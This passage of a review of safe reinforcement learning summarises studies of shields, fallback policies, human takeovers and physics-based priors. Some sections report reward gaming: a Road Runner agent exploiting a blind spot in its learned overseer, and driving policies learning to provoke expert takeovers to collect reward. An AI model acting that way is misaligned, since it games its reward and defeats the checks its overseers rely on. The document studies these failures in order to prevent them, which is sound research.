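Further training is the most convincing explanation. In the grid tasks, the policy could learn from its mistakes after the shield was removed, while the Snake policies were not trained further. The many violations after sudden removal fit this explanation, because they suggest that the grid policies had not fully learned the rule by then.

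The unshielded agents used for comparison also differed in how well they learned. In Snake, frequent rewards for apples helped the unshielded agent become a strong player. In the grid tasks, rewards were so rare that unshielded agents often failed to learn the task. For example, an agent moving at random in the maze crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 with one. In the task with patrols, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner and earned −100, while the best possible result was +991.

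The shield therefore helped the agent find the goal, and after the shield was removed, the agent could still use what it had learned about the route. When Carr and colleagues let the agent see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks without a shield. This suggests that much of the shield's benefit came from making a difficult task easier to learn.

The grid agents also kept some expert knowledge after losing the shield, because a separate component still used a model of the task to give them a list of the states they might be in. Their dangers may also have been easier to learn, since traps stay in place, whereas an opposing snake keeps creating new dangers.

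The size of the penalty is a less likely cause. In three of the grid tasks, the penalty for failing is as large as the reward for reaching the goal, and in Snake the penalty for losing is as large as the reward for winning. The choice of algorithm may matter, but the experiments do not isolate its effect.

To help separate these explanations, researchers could stop training the grid policies at episode 1,000 and test them without a shield, and they could withdraw the Snake shield gradually. For now, keeping the shield after training is safer. If engineers want to remove it, they should withdraw it gradually in a simulator, where violations do no harm, and then test the finished policy without it.

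### Shields that stay in place

Building a shield used to require knowing specialised modelling languages. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that adds shields to common training programs, along with MiniGridSafe, a set of grid games for testing shields. The user states what must not happen and how much risk to allow, and the software generates the model for each game.

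In one game, the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for slipping into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents five times without a shield and five times with each of two shields, one allowing a 1% risk per action and the other 0.1%. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agents eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

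In another game, the agent has to avoid an opponent that patrols a fixed route. The shield allows only actions that are safe even if the opponent moves in the worst possible way. Shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal, but unshielded agents never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

These results show that a shield can make training safer and more effective. However, Pranger and Könighofer did not test the policies without their shields, so the agents may have learned only to reach the goal, relying on the shield to avoid danger. The shield's model also matches the game by design, whereas an expert's description of a real workplace may not be accurate.

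### A learned shield for chess

A shield can also learn from labelled mistakes. In *Oracle-Guided Soft Shielding for Safe Move Prediction in Chess*, Rajendran, Arnez and colleagues (2026) used the chess engine Stockfish to label moves. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened Stockfish's evaluation of the position by at least 100 centipawns, roughly the value of a pawn.

One network learned to predict strong moves, starting with 10,000 games that had ended in checkmate. A second network learned from Stockfish's evaluations to estimate the chance that a move is a blunder. The main version of the shield picks the first network's highest-rated move among those with an estimated blunder risk of 30% or less. If there is no such move, it plays the highest-rated move overall.

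Rajendran and colleagues tested each method in 100 games against Stockfish. They also tested SafeDAgger, which trains the policy on Stockfish's corrections and then lets it play without a shield.

| Choice of move | Blunder rate | Median loss per move, in centipawns |
|---|---|---|
| Random legal move | 36.8% | 66.8 |
| Random move with estimated risk up to 50% | 27.6% | 32.7 |
| Highest-rated move | 26.3% | 28.3 |
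| Highest-rated move, SafeDAgger | 24.5% | 25.8 |
| Highest-rated move with estimated risk up to 30% | 24.1% | 24.4 |
| Best combined score for rating and risk | 24.3% | 43.9 |
| Random choice from the top five, SafeDAgger | 28.8% | 34.4 |
| Least risky of the top five | 25.3% | 34.8 |

The second network clearly provides useful information, because filtering random moves by risk reduced blunders by about 9 percentage points. The benefit was much smaller for a policy that already chose sensible moves. Its blunder rate fell from 26.3% to 24.1%, a difference that could be due to chance given the uncertainty in these figures. Almost a quarter of the moves were still blunders, so this shield protects far less than one that blocks every unsafe action.

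SafeDAgger without a shield did almost as well as the main version with one, and the difference was not statistically significant. In this case, training on corrections reduced blunders about as much as checking each move during play.

Rajendran and colleagues put more weight on the results for the top five moves, where their shield had a significantly lower blunder rate than SafeDAgger. They describe this as safer exploration, but they measure exploration by the number of moves a program considers, not the variety of moves it plays. The shield's blunder rate is probably lower partly because it always plays the least risky of the five moves, while SafeDAgger picks one at random.

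The combined score weights the first network's rating at 0.6 and safety at 0.4. Choosing moves by this score produced slightly fewer blunders than playing the highest-rated move, but the median loss per move rose from 28.3 to 43.9 centipawns. In the terms used for other policies, it led to somewhat fewer risky decisions but more wrong ones, so avoiding large mistakes can lead to more small ones.

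### Handing control to a cautious policy

A system can also hand control to a policy that is safe but not very good at the task, instead of replacing a single action. Engineers can write such a policy by hand, for example a controller that simply brakes. Rule-interposing learning, from 2019, was an early method that used hand-written knowledge like this. Simple rules override some of a network's choices during training to speed up learning and avoid disastrous experiments.

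A hand-written or specially designed controller is not always the best substitute for an unsafe action. Krasowski and colleagues describe an energy-management study in which a backup controller did better than random safe actions. But in their own quadrotor tests with a penalty, random safe actions earned more reward than a backup controller with both versions of PPO and with SAC, and only slightly less with TD3.

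Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, take the cautious policy from a simulator or from existing records. Their method, SOOPER, lets a new policy act as long as

c_{<t} + γ^t Q(s_t, a_t) < d

where c_{<t} is the cost so far, d is the cost limit, and Q is a deliberately high estimate of the cost to come if the new policy takes action a_t and the cautious policy then takes over. For example, suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 6 and there is no discounting. If the estimate is 3, the new policy can act. If it is 5, the total would be 11, so the cautious policy takes control.

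The estimate comes from a model that SOOPER learns from experience, and it is higher where the model is uncertain. The cautious policy therefore takes over sooner in unfamiliar situations. As the model improves, the new policy can act in more situations.

SOOPER also accounts for interventions when it trains the new policy in the learned model. Each simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the new policy then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would earn from that point on. If this estimate is 50 and the new policy could safely earn 70 by continuing, it gains 20 by avoiding the handover. If it could earn only 40, handing over is better by 10. A fixed penalty may discourage a handover even when the cautious policy would do better.

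Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is already safe and that the model's margins of error include the system's true behaviour. They report that SOOPER was safer and earned more reward than competing methods in simulated benchmarks, and they tested it on real hardware. The guarantee applies to the two policies used together, so it does not show that the new policy would be safe alone.

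## Experiments in which experts demonstrate or take over

A driver who can't write down a complete rule for joining a busy road can still show how to do it. Researchers can record experts at work and train a network to copy them, or have an expert watch the network and take control when it goes wrong. In many experiments the expert is itself a trained network or a program, because people are slow and expensive. A method that works with a simulated expert may not work with a person.

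### Why copying an expert can fail

Copying, also known as behaviour cloning, trains the network to give the same action as the expert in each demonstrated state. But a good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so driving demonstrations contain few examples of how to get back from the edge. A small steering error can therefore lead to others.

Suppose a network makes an error on 0.1% of steps in familiar states, and that after its first error it gets every later step wrong. A run of 100 steps then has about 5 wrong steps on average, and a run of 200 has about 19. Doubling the length almost quadruples the number of wrong steps. If the network could recover immediately from each error, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

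DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method from 2011, fills the gap with examples from the states that the network itself reaches:

1. Train the network on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the network act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again and repeat.

In early training rounds, the expert's actions often replace the network's or are blended with them, and this help fades over time. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) note in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that human experts have too little control under DAgger, because the robot carries out their actions only some of the time. HG-DAgger, a later version, lets a person take full control at any moment and trains the network on what the person does.

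*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared copying with DAgger in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and broken-down cars. The simulated expert reached its destination in 86% of test runs, policies that copied 250,000 steps of its driving in 57%, and DAgger policies in 66%. But the copying policies had fewer collisions, 0.13 per run compared with 0.67 for DAgger, because they drove cautiously, at about 15 km/h.

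Copying also left many collisions in a more recent test. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current vision-language models, which take in images and text, on navigating simulated city streets. In the hardest setting, with instructions but no extra training, the models arrived in 94.1% of runs but averaged about 41 collisions per run. They arrived without any collision, hazard or traffic violation in only 0.7% of runs.

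Pedestrians and cars kept moving while a model decided what to do, and about 84% of the collisions happened during that time. When the simulator paused for each decision, the average fell to 3.3 collisions. Longer reasoning slightly reduced collisions while the agent was moving but greatly increased those while it was deciding.

Xu and colleagues then used the simulator for training. Copying examples cut collisions per 100 metres of progress to about 38% of the level with instructions alone. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored runs and their rewards, cut them to about 11% of that level. It may have done better because copying treats every departure from the example as the same kind of mistake, while a reward can penalize a collision much more than a detour.

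### Four hours of human oversight

Human supervision prevents accidents only while someone is watching, and reinforcement learning can take millions of steps. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a second network to imitate the supervisor.

Two of the researchers watched agents play three Atari games, which they slowed down to give themselves time to react. In each game, they counted one outcome as a catastrophe: moving to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A player can avoid all of these by changing action at the last moment, so the supervisors did not need to be good at the games.

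Whenever an agent was about to cause a catastrophe, a human supervisor substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. After about four hours, a network called the Blocker learned from these decisions and replaced the supervisor for the rest of training. The Blocker is a kind of shield based on human decisions instead of a written rule.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents overseen by a human and then by the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

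Other agents received the penalty but had no Blocker after the human left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode, so the best policy would never cause a catastrophe. But the agents continued to cause catastrophes at a low rate.

The researchers traced this in Pong to forgetting. After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 30% as training continued. When learning was switched off, attempted catastrophes fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode, and to zero when the agent also always chose its highest-rated action. A penalty that is large enough in theory may therefore fail because the network stops encountering the mistake and forgets about it.

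In Road Runner, an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. After 16 million frames, an agent overseen by an early version of the Blocker discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to recognise the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level seen without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

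Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time to judge one observation, N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker has to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations per attempt. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days. As a policy improves, a supervisor therefore has to watch for much longer to see each remaining mistake.

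### A bound on risk during training

Peng and colleagues designed a method, EGPO, in which the expert also shows the policy how to get out of trouble. At each step, the program calculates how likely the expert would be to choose the policy's action. If this probability is below a threshold η, the expert takes over. The policy learns from the expert's actions as well as its own.

The researchers prove a bound on the risk during training. They assume that in every state the expert's chance of an unsafe action is at most ε. The expected number of unsafe steps, with later steps discounted by γ, is then at most

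ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

where K is the size of the largest set of actions that the program accepts in any state. Raising η makes this set smaller and lowers the bound.

As a simple example, suppose the policy chooses from a short list of actions. If the expert takes an unsafe action at most 0.01% of the time, and the program accepts only actions that the expert would take at least 5% of the time, then no accepted action can be unsafe.

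Steering is continuous, however, so the expert may give a tiny probability to a very narrow range of dangerous angles, and the program may accept them. The proof treats the policy's probability density as at most 1, so the policy cannot choose such a narrow range most of the time. A trained policy's density can be much higher, so the proof does not fully cover the driving task in the experiments.

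The assumption about the expert is also demanding, because it must hold in states that only a beginner would get into. The simulated expert in the experiments averaged 1.26 collisions per test run. The bound applies only while the expert is ready to take over, not to the policy on its own.

In tests without the expert, EGPO policies succeeded in 85% of runs, almost as often as the expert, and had 0.56 collisions per run. Training with two weaker experts, whose success rates were 60% and 30%, led to more collisions during training and lower test rewards. A fixed rule for takeovers, based on the distance to other cars and the edge of the road, reduced the policy's success rate to 57%.

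A small trial with a real person on a single map gave similar results. After 15,000 steps, the policy succeeded in 90% of runs, with a total collision cost of about 6 during training. SAC with a Lagrangian penalty succeeded in 94%, but it took 185,000 steps and had a total collision cost of about 450.

### Policies that provoke takeovers

EGPO uses a self-adjusting penalty to limit how often the expert takes over. When Peng and colleagues removed this limit, the policy learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, and its success rate without the expert was 0%. During training, the expert took over when the policy drove this way, then drove well and collected reward. The algorithm credited this reward to the action that had caused the takeover.

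Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, found the same behaviour with a real person as the expert. Their method, HACO, uses no reward from the simulator. It gives the person's actions a higher estimated value than the actions they replaced, encourages the policy to explore where the person does not intervene, and penalises it for causing takeovers. Without this penalty, the policy again drove towards the edge of the road and never reached its destination.

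The size of the penalty also matters. Li and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty of 1 for each takeover, and the resulting policy did not move at all. They suggest that people often take over slightly late, when the policy may already be correcting its mistake, so the penalty falls on a good action. HACO instead uses

C = 1 − cos(policy's action, person's action)

and applies this only at the first step of a takeover. Each action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration, and the cosine measures whether the two pairs point in the same direction. If the policy chooses (0.5, 0.5) and the person (0.4, 0.6), the penalty is about 0.02. If the person brakes instead, with (0.4, −0.6), it is about 1.2. One drawback is that the formula ignores the strength of an action. A policy that brakes gently when the person brakes hard receives no penalty if neither of them steers.

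The table compares HACO with other methods in MetaDrive. In each experiment, the demonstrations and takeovers come from one person. SAC learns without human help but loses reward for collisions. IWR is similar to HG-DAgger but gives takeovers more weight in training.

| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Success in tests | Collisions per test run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | – | – | 98% | 0.16 |
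| SAC with collision penalty | 1,000,000 | about 2,770 | 82% | 0.73 |
| Copying | 36,000 | – | 1% | 1.00 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% | 2.38 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 64% | 3.39 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |

HACO made training much safer and faster. Human takeovers prevented accidents, and training took about 50 minutes, with the person in control for about 28% of the steps. But the finished policy collided about as often as one trained with SAC, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, and five times as often as the human driver.

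Copying did far worse here than in the experiments of Peng and colleagues, where it succeeded in 57% of runs. The human recordings were only about a seventh as long, so the difference may not come from using a human driver.

How the person takes over also affects the result. The success rate fell to 40% when the driver took over less often and for longer each time. The policy can also pick up habits from rescues. People usually slow the car down to get it out of danger, and the HACO policies drove slowly and gave way often. Li and colleagues ran HACO three times, but ran some of the variants and the other methods with takeovers only once, so small differences between them mean little.

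### Applying a correction to the steps ahead

A takeover normally corrects the policy only in the states where the person is in control. If the person steers away early, the policy may never learn what to do closer to the obstacle. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends each correction to states the car would have reached without it.

Their program predicts the car's path over the next ten steps, about one second, and shows it on the screen. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over. The program then assumes that the person's action would also have been better than the policy's action in the first few predicted states. For each of these states s, training reduces the loss

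−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s))

where a⁺ is the person's action, a⁻ is the policy's action, β is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to the person's action and less to its own earlier choice. The policy also copies the person's actions in the usual way.

The assumption becomes less reliable further ahead. Steering left may be right for the next few steps but take the car into a barrier if the steering continues. Cai and colleagues prove that the gap between the policy and the person depends partly on how well the training states match those the policy visits and on how accurate the assumed preferences are. Looking further ahead improves the match but makes the preferences less accurate. In MetaDrive, looking four steps ahead worked best.

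With real people supervising, the policy succeeded in 76% of test runs after 10,000 training steps, which took 12 minutes. The person was in control for 29% of the steps. The next best method, PVP, reached 46% with the person in control for 49% of the steps. HACO reached 11%. It had reached 83% after 30,000 steps in its own study, so the short training may have put it at a disadvantage.

With a simulated expert, the new method reached a success rate of 81%. Cai and colleagues also used this expert to test which parts of the method mattered, and success fell to 42% without the preferences for predicted states. Human experiments support the method's overall advantage, but the explanation for it was tested only with a simulated expert that takes over whenever the predicted path contains a crash. A person may miss some predicted crashes, and the method assumes that every correction is the best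 possible one.

### How good human corrections are

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The researchers then trained a separate policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge the human and robot actions.

The human action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the person, so some people did little better than chance. Corrections were also worse than demonstrations. After a typical action during a takeover, the task would take about 3.2 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times in demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot was further from success at the end than at the start.

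These figures may be too harsh, because a robot can often pick up an object from either side, and the policy used as a judge may undervalue a method it did not learn. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and trained policies often solved a task in different ways. Still, the results cast doubt on methods that treat every correction as the right answer.

The study also found that people tended to take over after the robot had made little progress for a while, rather than in response to a single bad action. So they were often reacting to wrong decisions, not risky ones, and people watching a fast car might behave differently.

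The timing of takeovers matters for experiments with simulated experts, many of which take over as soon as an action looks bad. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that is more likely to take over when progress stalls. It identified 61% of the moments when real people took over, while a supervisor that judged single actions identified 45%. Both raised many false alarms. Only 17.5% of the first supervisor's takeovers and 11.4% of the second's matched real ones.

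The researchers then ranked six training methods by their success with four real people on two simulated tasks. The new simulated supervisor, based on progress, gave the same ranking, while the one based on single actions favoured HG-DAgger. The match is weak evidence for the new supervisor because the test included only six methods and four people. But the difference between the two supervisors' results shows that the choice of simulated supervisor can change which method appears best.

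Since corrections are unreliable, Q-OIL uses them mainly as suggestions about what to try. The robot receives a small bonus b for each step under human control, which encourages it to explore similar actions. With ordinary training, the bonus could lead the robot to provoke takeovers, because it would also raise the value of the actions before them. For example, if b is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the action just before a takeover would gain 0.099 in value.

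Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of value. One includes only the task reward r. The other, which guides the policy, aims for

r + b + γ × (value of the next state from the task reward alone)

An action just before a takeover therefore gains nothing from the bonus. In simulation, the method worked with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but a version with a single estimate failed when the bonus was large.

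Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested Q-OIL on real robots with human supervisors. With Q-OIL, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none for a method that combined copying with reinforcement learning. Q-OIL also succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at pouring coffee beans from a test tube, compared with 3. The supervisor was in control for less of the training in both tasks. These results measure whether the robot finished its task, so they provide little evidence about serious harm.

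### What late takeovers leave out

A supervisor who takes over just before a robot hits a tree shows it how to avoid the tree, but not how to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues point out that supervisors may wait longer to take over as a policy improves, because they begin to trust it to recover by itself.

One experiment measured the effect of delayed takeovers with a simulated expert supervising a humanoid robot, which was too difficult for people to control. With the same amount of expert data each time, HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. Runs also ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

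Zhu and colleagues then developed a method that accounts for delay and tested it with human experts in simulated traffic. After each takeover, the expert rates the situation from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a takeover that came too late. The program uses the ratings to compare short stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover must contain more error than one that did not, provided the expert was at least as tolerant of errors during the stretch that led to the takeover. A network learns from many such comparisons to estimate a penalty for each action. The policy then learns to keep this penalty low as well as to copy the expert.

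The table shows how often the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Task | HG-DAgger | Method that accounts for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 40% |

The policy also travelled much further on the highway and completed the roundabout more often. At the intersection, both methods completed the task in about half of the runs, and the difference in failures is small enough to be due to chance. The large gain on the highway came from more than 2,200 takeovers, and about a third of runs still ended in failure. When the researchers replaced the experts' ratings with rough guesses, the failure rate on the highway rose to 58%, so the method depends on people judging their own delays fairly well.

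### Asking for advice only when it is needed

A policy can also ask for help itself, so nobody has to watch it constantly. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) tested this at simulated intersections without traffic lights. The expert was a program that was given the position of every car, including those hidden from the policy.

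The policy requests advice when either of two measures is unusually high. The first is disagreement between several copies of the network's final layers, each trained on different data. High disagreement suggests the situation is unfamiliar. The second is the spread of possible bad outcomes for the action the policy is about to take. This can be high even in a familiar place, such as a junction where a wall hides the traffic.

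Advice for a single step at a time made almost no difference. When the policy followed the expert for five steps and then had to act alone for at least five, its success rate rose from 67% to 74% in fairly dense traffic and from 55% to 61% in the densest. The policy could use advice in up to half of its training. Raising this limit to three quarters reduced success to 64% and 47%, worse than with no advice. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to overreliance on the expert. Each result comes from three training runs, and the gains are only slightly larger than the usual variation between results.

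No person took part in these experiments. When a request arrived, a human adviser would have to make sense of an unfamiliar situation, which may take longer than the half-second or so before a car needs to brake.

### Preferences with reasons

People can avoid the time pressure by judging recordings afterwards. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), real users did this for a car racing game. A network first learns from old recordings to simulate the game. The user drives for a few minutes in this simulation, where crashes do no harm, and then compares pairs of short clips. For each pair, the user says which clip is better and whether safety is the reason.

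A second network learns a reward that explains these choices. If D is the difference in total reward between two clips, the predicted chance that the user prefers the first is

1/(1 + e^(−D))

An ordinary preference might have a target of 0.75, which the network matches when the difference D is about 1.1. A preference given for safety reasons might have a target of 0.95, which requires a D of about 2.9. The network therefore learns to score an unsafe clip much lower than one that is merely slow. The car then uses the learned reward and the simulation to plan its actions.

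Kazantzidis and colleagues found that adding safety reasons could make the car significantly safer or reduce the particular danger the user had named, but sometimes worsened the car's performance or other aspects of its safety. For example, a user who objects mainly to driving on grass may get a car that stays on the road but responds less to other cars.

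## Experiments with expert knowledge built into the network

Experts can build their knowledge into the network itself, as well as into its training data through demonstrations and takeovers. They can choose the network's starting weights, have it adjust a controller that engineers designed, or decide which inputs can affect which outputs. Most tests of these methods measure learning speed or reward, and only a few count unsafe behaviour.

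### Starting from an expert's decision tree

Carmel and Katz used a decision tree to detect mistakes, whereas *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (Silva and Gombolay, 2021) turns a tree into the policy. An expert writes a few yes-or-no tests that lead to actions, and a program converts this tree into a neural network called a ProLoNet. Reinforcement learning then improves the network.

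For example, an expert could give the Turtlebot two tests:

1. Is the nearest object ahead more than 0.2 metres away? If not, turn right.
2. If it is, is the target more than 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) to the left? If so, turn left. Otherwise, move forward.

An ordinary tree answers each test with a plain yes or no. A ProLoNet instead calculates a value between 0 (no) and 1 (yes):

D = σ(α(w·x − c)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

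Here x is the state, the weights w select what to test, c is the threshold and α sets how sharp the test is. In the first test, w is 1 for the front laser and 0 for everything else, and c is 0.2.

Suppose α is 20, an object is 0.1 metres ahead and the target is 0.2 radians to the left. Both tests then give σ(−2), which is 0.119. The network multiplies the values along each path through the tree:

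- Turn right: 1 − 0.119 = 0.881
- Turn left: 0.119 × 0.119 = 0.014
- Move forward: 0.119 × 0.881 = 0.105

The original tree would never move forward here, but the network gives this action some weight from the start. Silva and Gombolay treat such values as probabilities in their example. Their full method also applies softmax, a formula that brings the values closer together, which would raise the chance of moving forward to 24%.

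The smooth version is easier to train. A small change in the threshold of a yes-or-no test usually has no effect on the action, so it gives the algorithm no information about which direction is better. In a ProLoNet, the same change slightly alters the probability of each action, so the algorithm can adjust the threshold in the direction that earns more reward. The network can also grow by adding tests, which start with random weights.

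### How much the head start helps

The table shows the average total reward, in thousands, on three tasks. For the last column, Silva and Gombolay randomly reversed the sign of roughly 5% of the expert's settings.

| Task | Expert start | Random start | Expert start with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 449 | 401 | 426 |
| Lunar Lander | 86 | 55 | 50 |
| Hunting enemies in StarCraft II | 8.9 | −1.3 | 5.1 |

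The expert's rules helped most in StarCraft II, a complex strategy game. In Lunar Lander, a few errors removed the advantage, although the results for that task varied a lot between runs.

In full games of StarCraft II, the untrained ProLoNet won between 10.7% and 14.1% of games, depending on the difficulty. After training, it won every game at the two easiest levels, 82.2% at medium and 26% at hard. The other methods won no games, including one that had first learned to imitate the same expert rules and one that used the shape of the expert's decision tree but had to learn the tests from scratch.

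Silva and Gombolay also asked 15 people, mostly computer science students, to write rules for two drones tracking wildfires. Networks that started from these rules had a median reward of −23 before training and −7.9 after it, compared with −87 and −52 for networks that started randomly. People without special training can therefore provide a useful starting point in a short session. But these experiments measured reward, wins and distance from the fires, so they provide no evidence that the policies took fewer dangerous actions.

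### Adjusting a physics-based controller

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep the expert's controller in place throughout training. Their method, Phy-DRL, adds together two actions:

action = learned action + F·s

The state s describes how far the system is from its target, and F is a fixed set of numbers that engineers calculate from a simplified physical model. The network only has to learn to correct this controller's errors.

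Engineers also use the model to define a danger score V(s). It is 0 at the target and 1 at the edge of a region called the safety envelope, which lies within all the safety limits. They choose F so that, if the model were exact and the controller acted alone, each step would reduce V to less than αV, where α is below 1. (This α is unrelated to the one in ProLoNets.) The safety part of the reward is

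r = V predicted for the controller alone − V that actually follows

The next value of V is therefore less than αV − r. If r is at least α − 1 at every step, the next value is less than αV + 1 − α, which is at most 1 whenever V is at most 1, so a system that starts inside the envelope never leaves it. For a cart balancing a pole, Cao and colleagues set α to 0.98, so the actual danger score could exceed the predicted one by at most 0.02 at any step.

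The theorem holds even if the physical model is wrong, because r depends on what really happens. But it assumes that r stays above the bound, and training does not guarantee this. Engineers would have to check the bound throughout the envelope, which Cao and colleagues say is not yet practical. They also acknowledge that if the model is too inaccurate, there may be no policy that keeps the system inside the envelope.

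### Safety results for Phy-DRL

In the cart task, Cao and colleagues deliberately used a poor model that left out friction, among other things. The physics-based controller alone could not keep the cart and pole within their limits. With Phy-DRL, the system stayed inside the envelope in tests after 50,000 training steps. Policies trained without the controller, and with a different safety reward, did not do so even after 200,000 steps.

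The second task was to keep a simulated four-legged robot within limits on height, direction and speed on snowy and wet roads. After 1 million training steps, Phy-DRL stayed within the limits in all four tests, while an ordinary policy trained for 10 million steps broke them in all four. The physics-based controller used by itself stayed inside the smaller safety envelope in one test, and Phy-DRL did so in two.

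Unlike the ProLoNet results, these measure safety directly. However, the two trained robot policies differed in controller, reward and network, so the test cannot show which change mattered most. An appendix to the 2023 version of *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* tests the effect of the reward separately. For the two network sizes tested, a million training steps took an average of 351 and 348 episodes with the Phy-DRL reward, and 376 and 409 with the rival reward. Episodes ended early when the robot fell, so fewer episodes mean fewer falls. But a million steps would fill only 98 full-length episodes, so the robot still fell about 250 times or more during training.

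Later tests used conditions that Phy-DRL's model fitted less well. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) found that a policy trained in a simulator could not reliably keep a real four-legged robot safe, even though the training included random delays and changes in friction. They deliberately chose a target speed of 0.35 metres per second instead of the 0.6 used in training, which made the test harder.

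On simulated rough ground with patches of ice, the Phy-DRL robot collided with an obstacle after reaching one of four waypoints. In a similar test in *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025), it fell before reaching any. In both tests, a controller based only on physics reached all four. The controller in the test by Mao and colleagues updates its physical model from current sensor readings, whereas Phy-DRL keeps the model it started with. Adding a learning policy to this updating controller reduced the travel time from 55.5 to 45.3 seconds, a gain in performance rather than safety. Both studies report only one outcome per method, so they give little evidence of how often each would fail.

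### Removing connections that contradict physics

Phy-DRL can also stop a network from using inputs that physics rules out. Cao and colleagues give the example of a car's throttle control that prevents sliding. The right throttle command depends on the car's forward speed v and angular velocity ω, but not on its heading ζ.

The network first expands these three inputs into ten terms:

1, v, ω, ζ, v², vω, vζ, ω², ωζ, ζ²

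For the throttle, the program keeps only v, ω, v², vω and ω². It removes the connections from the other five terms, along with any connections in later layers through which those terms could still affect the throttle. Two states that differ only in heading must then produce the same throttle command. The steering command can still use all ten terms.

Cao and colleagues prove that the finished network respects these restrictions, but their experiments did not test the restrictions in a policy. The cart task used ordinary networks. In the robot task, they removed connections only from the critic, the network that predicts future reward during training. Two edited critics, with 4,636 and 8,081 parameters, led to higher rewards and steadier training than an ordinary critic with 35,585. An even smaller edited critic, with 2,391 parameters, did not. This is evidence of more efficient learning,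 but it does not show whether removing connections from a policy makes its actions safer.

### Building a network from written advice

Experts may find it easier to explain a strategy than to draw a tree or write equations. In *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge*, the language model GPT-4o turns written advice into a Knowledge Informed Model (KIM):

1. GPT-4o lists the quantities in the advice, such as the angle at which a spacecraft should tilt.
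2. It works out which quantities depend on which others, and whether they rise or fall together.
3. It writes a small network with these connections and rough starting weights.
4. Training on demonstrations then adjusts the weights.

For a simulated racing car, the expert advised steering less at high speed. GPT-4o turned this into

steering = w × (target heading − current heading) × (1 − speed)

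where 1 is the highest speed. With w at 1 and a difference in heading of 0.5, the car steers by 0.4 at a speed of 0.2, but by only 0.05 at a speed of 0.9. Demonstrations can change w, but they cannot remove the last factor.

In Lunar Lander, a KIM with just 15 parameters landed successfully more often than ordinary networks trained on the same demonstrations, by at least 20 percentage points against a network of similar size and at least 7 points against one 25 times as large. With ten demonstrations, it succeeded in 89.1% of tests, about the same as the expert program it learned from. With random starting weights, the rate was only 70.2%, so both the structure and the expert's knowledge of which quantities rise together mattered.

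This test favoured KIM because the researchers' advice described the expert program's own strategy. In the car task, a person supplied both the advice and the demonstrations. After ten demonstrations, KIM earned an average reward of 922, slightly more than the person's 913. When the researchers added random errors to KIM's actions, it kept about 65% of its reward, while an ordinary network lost much more.

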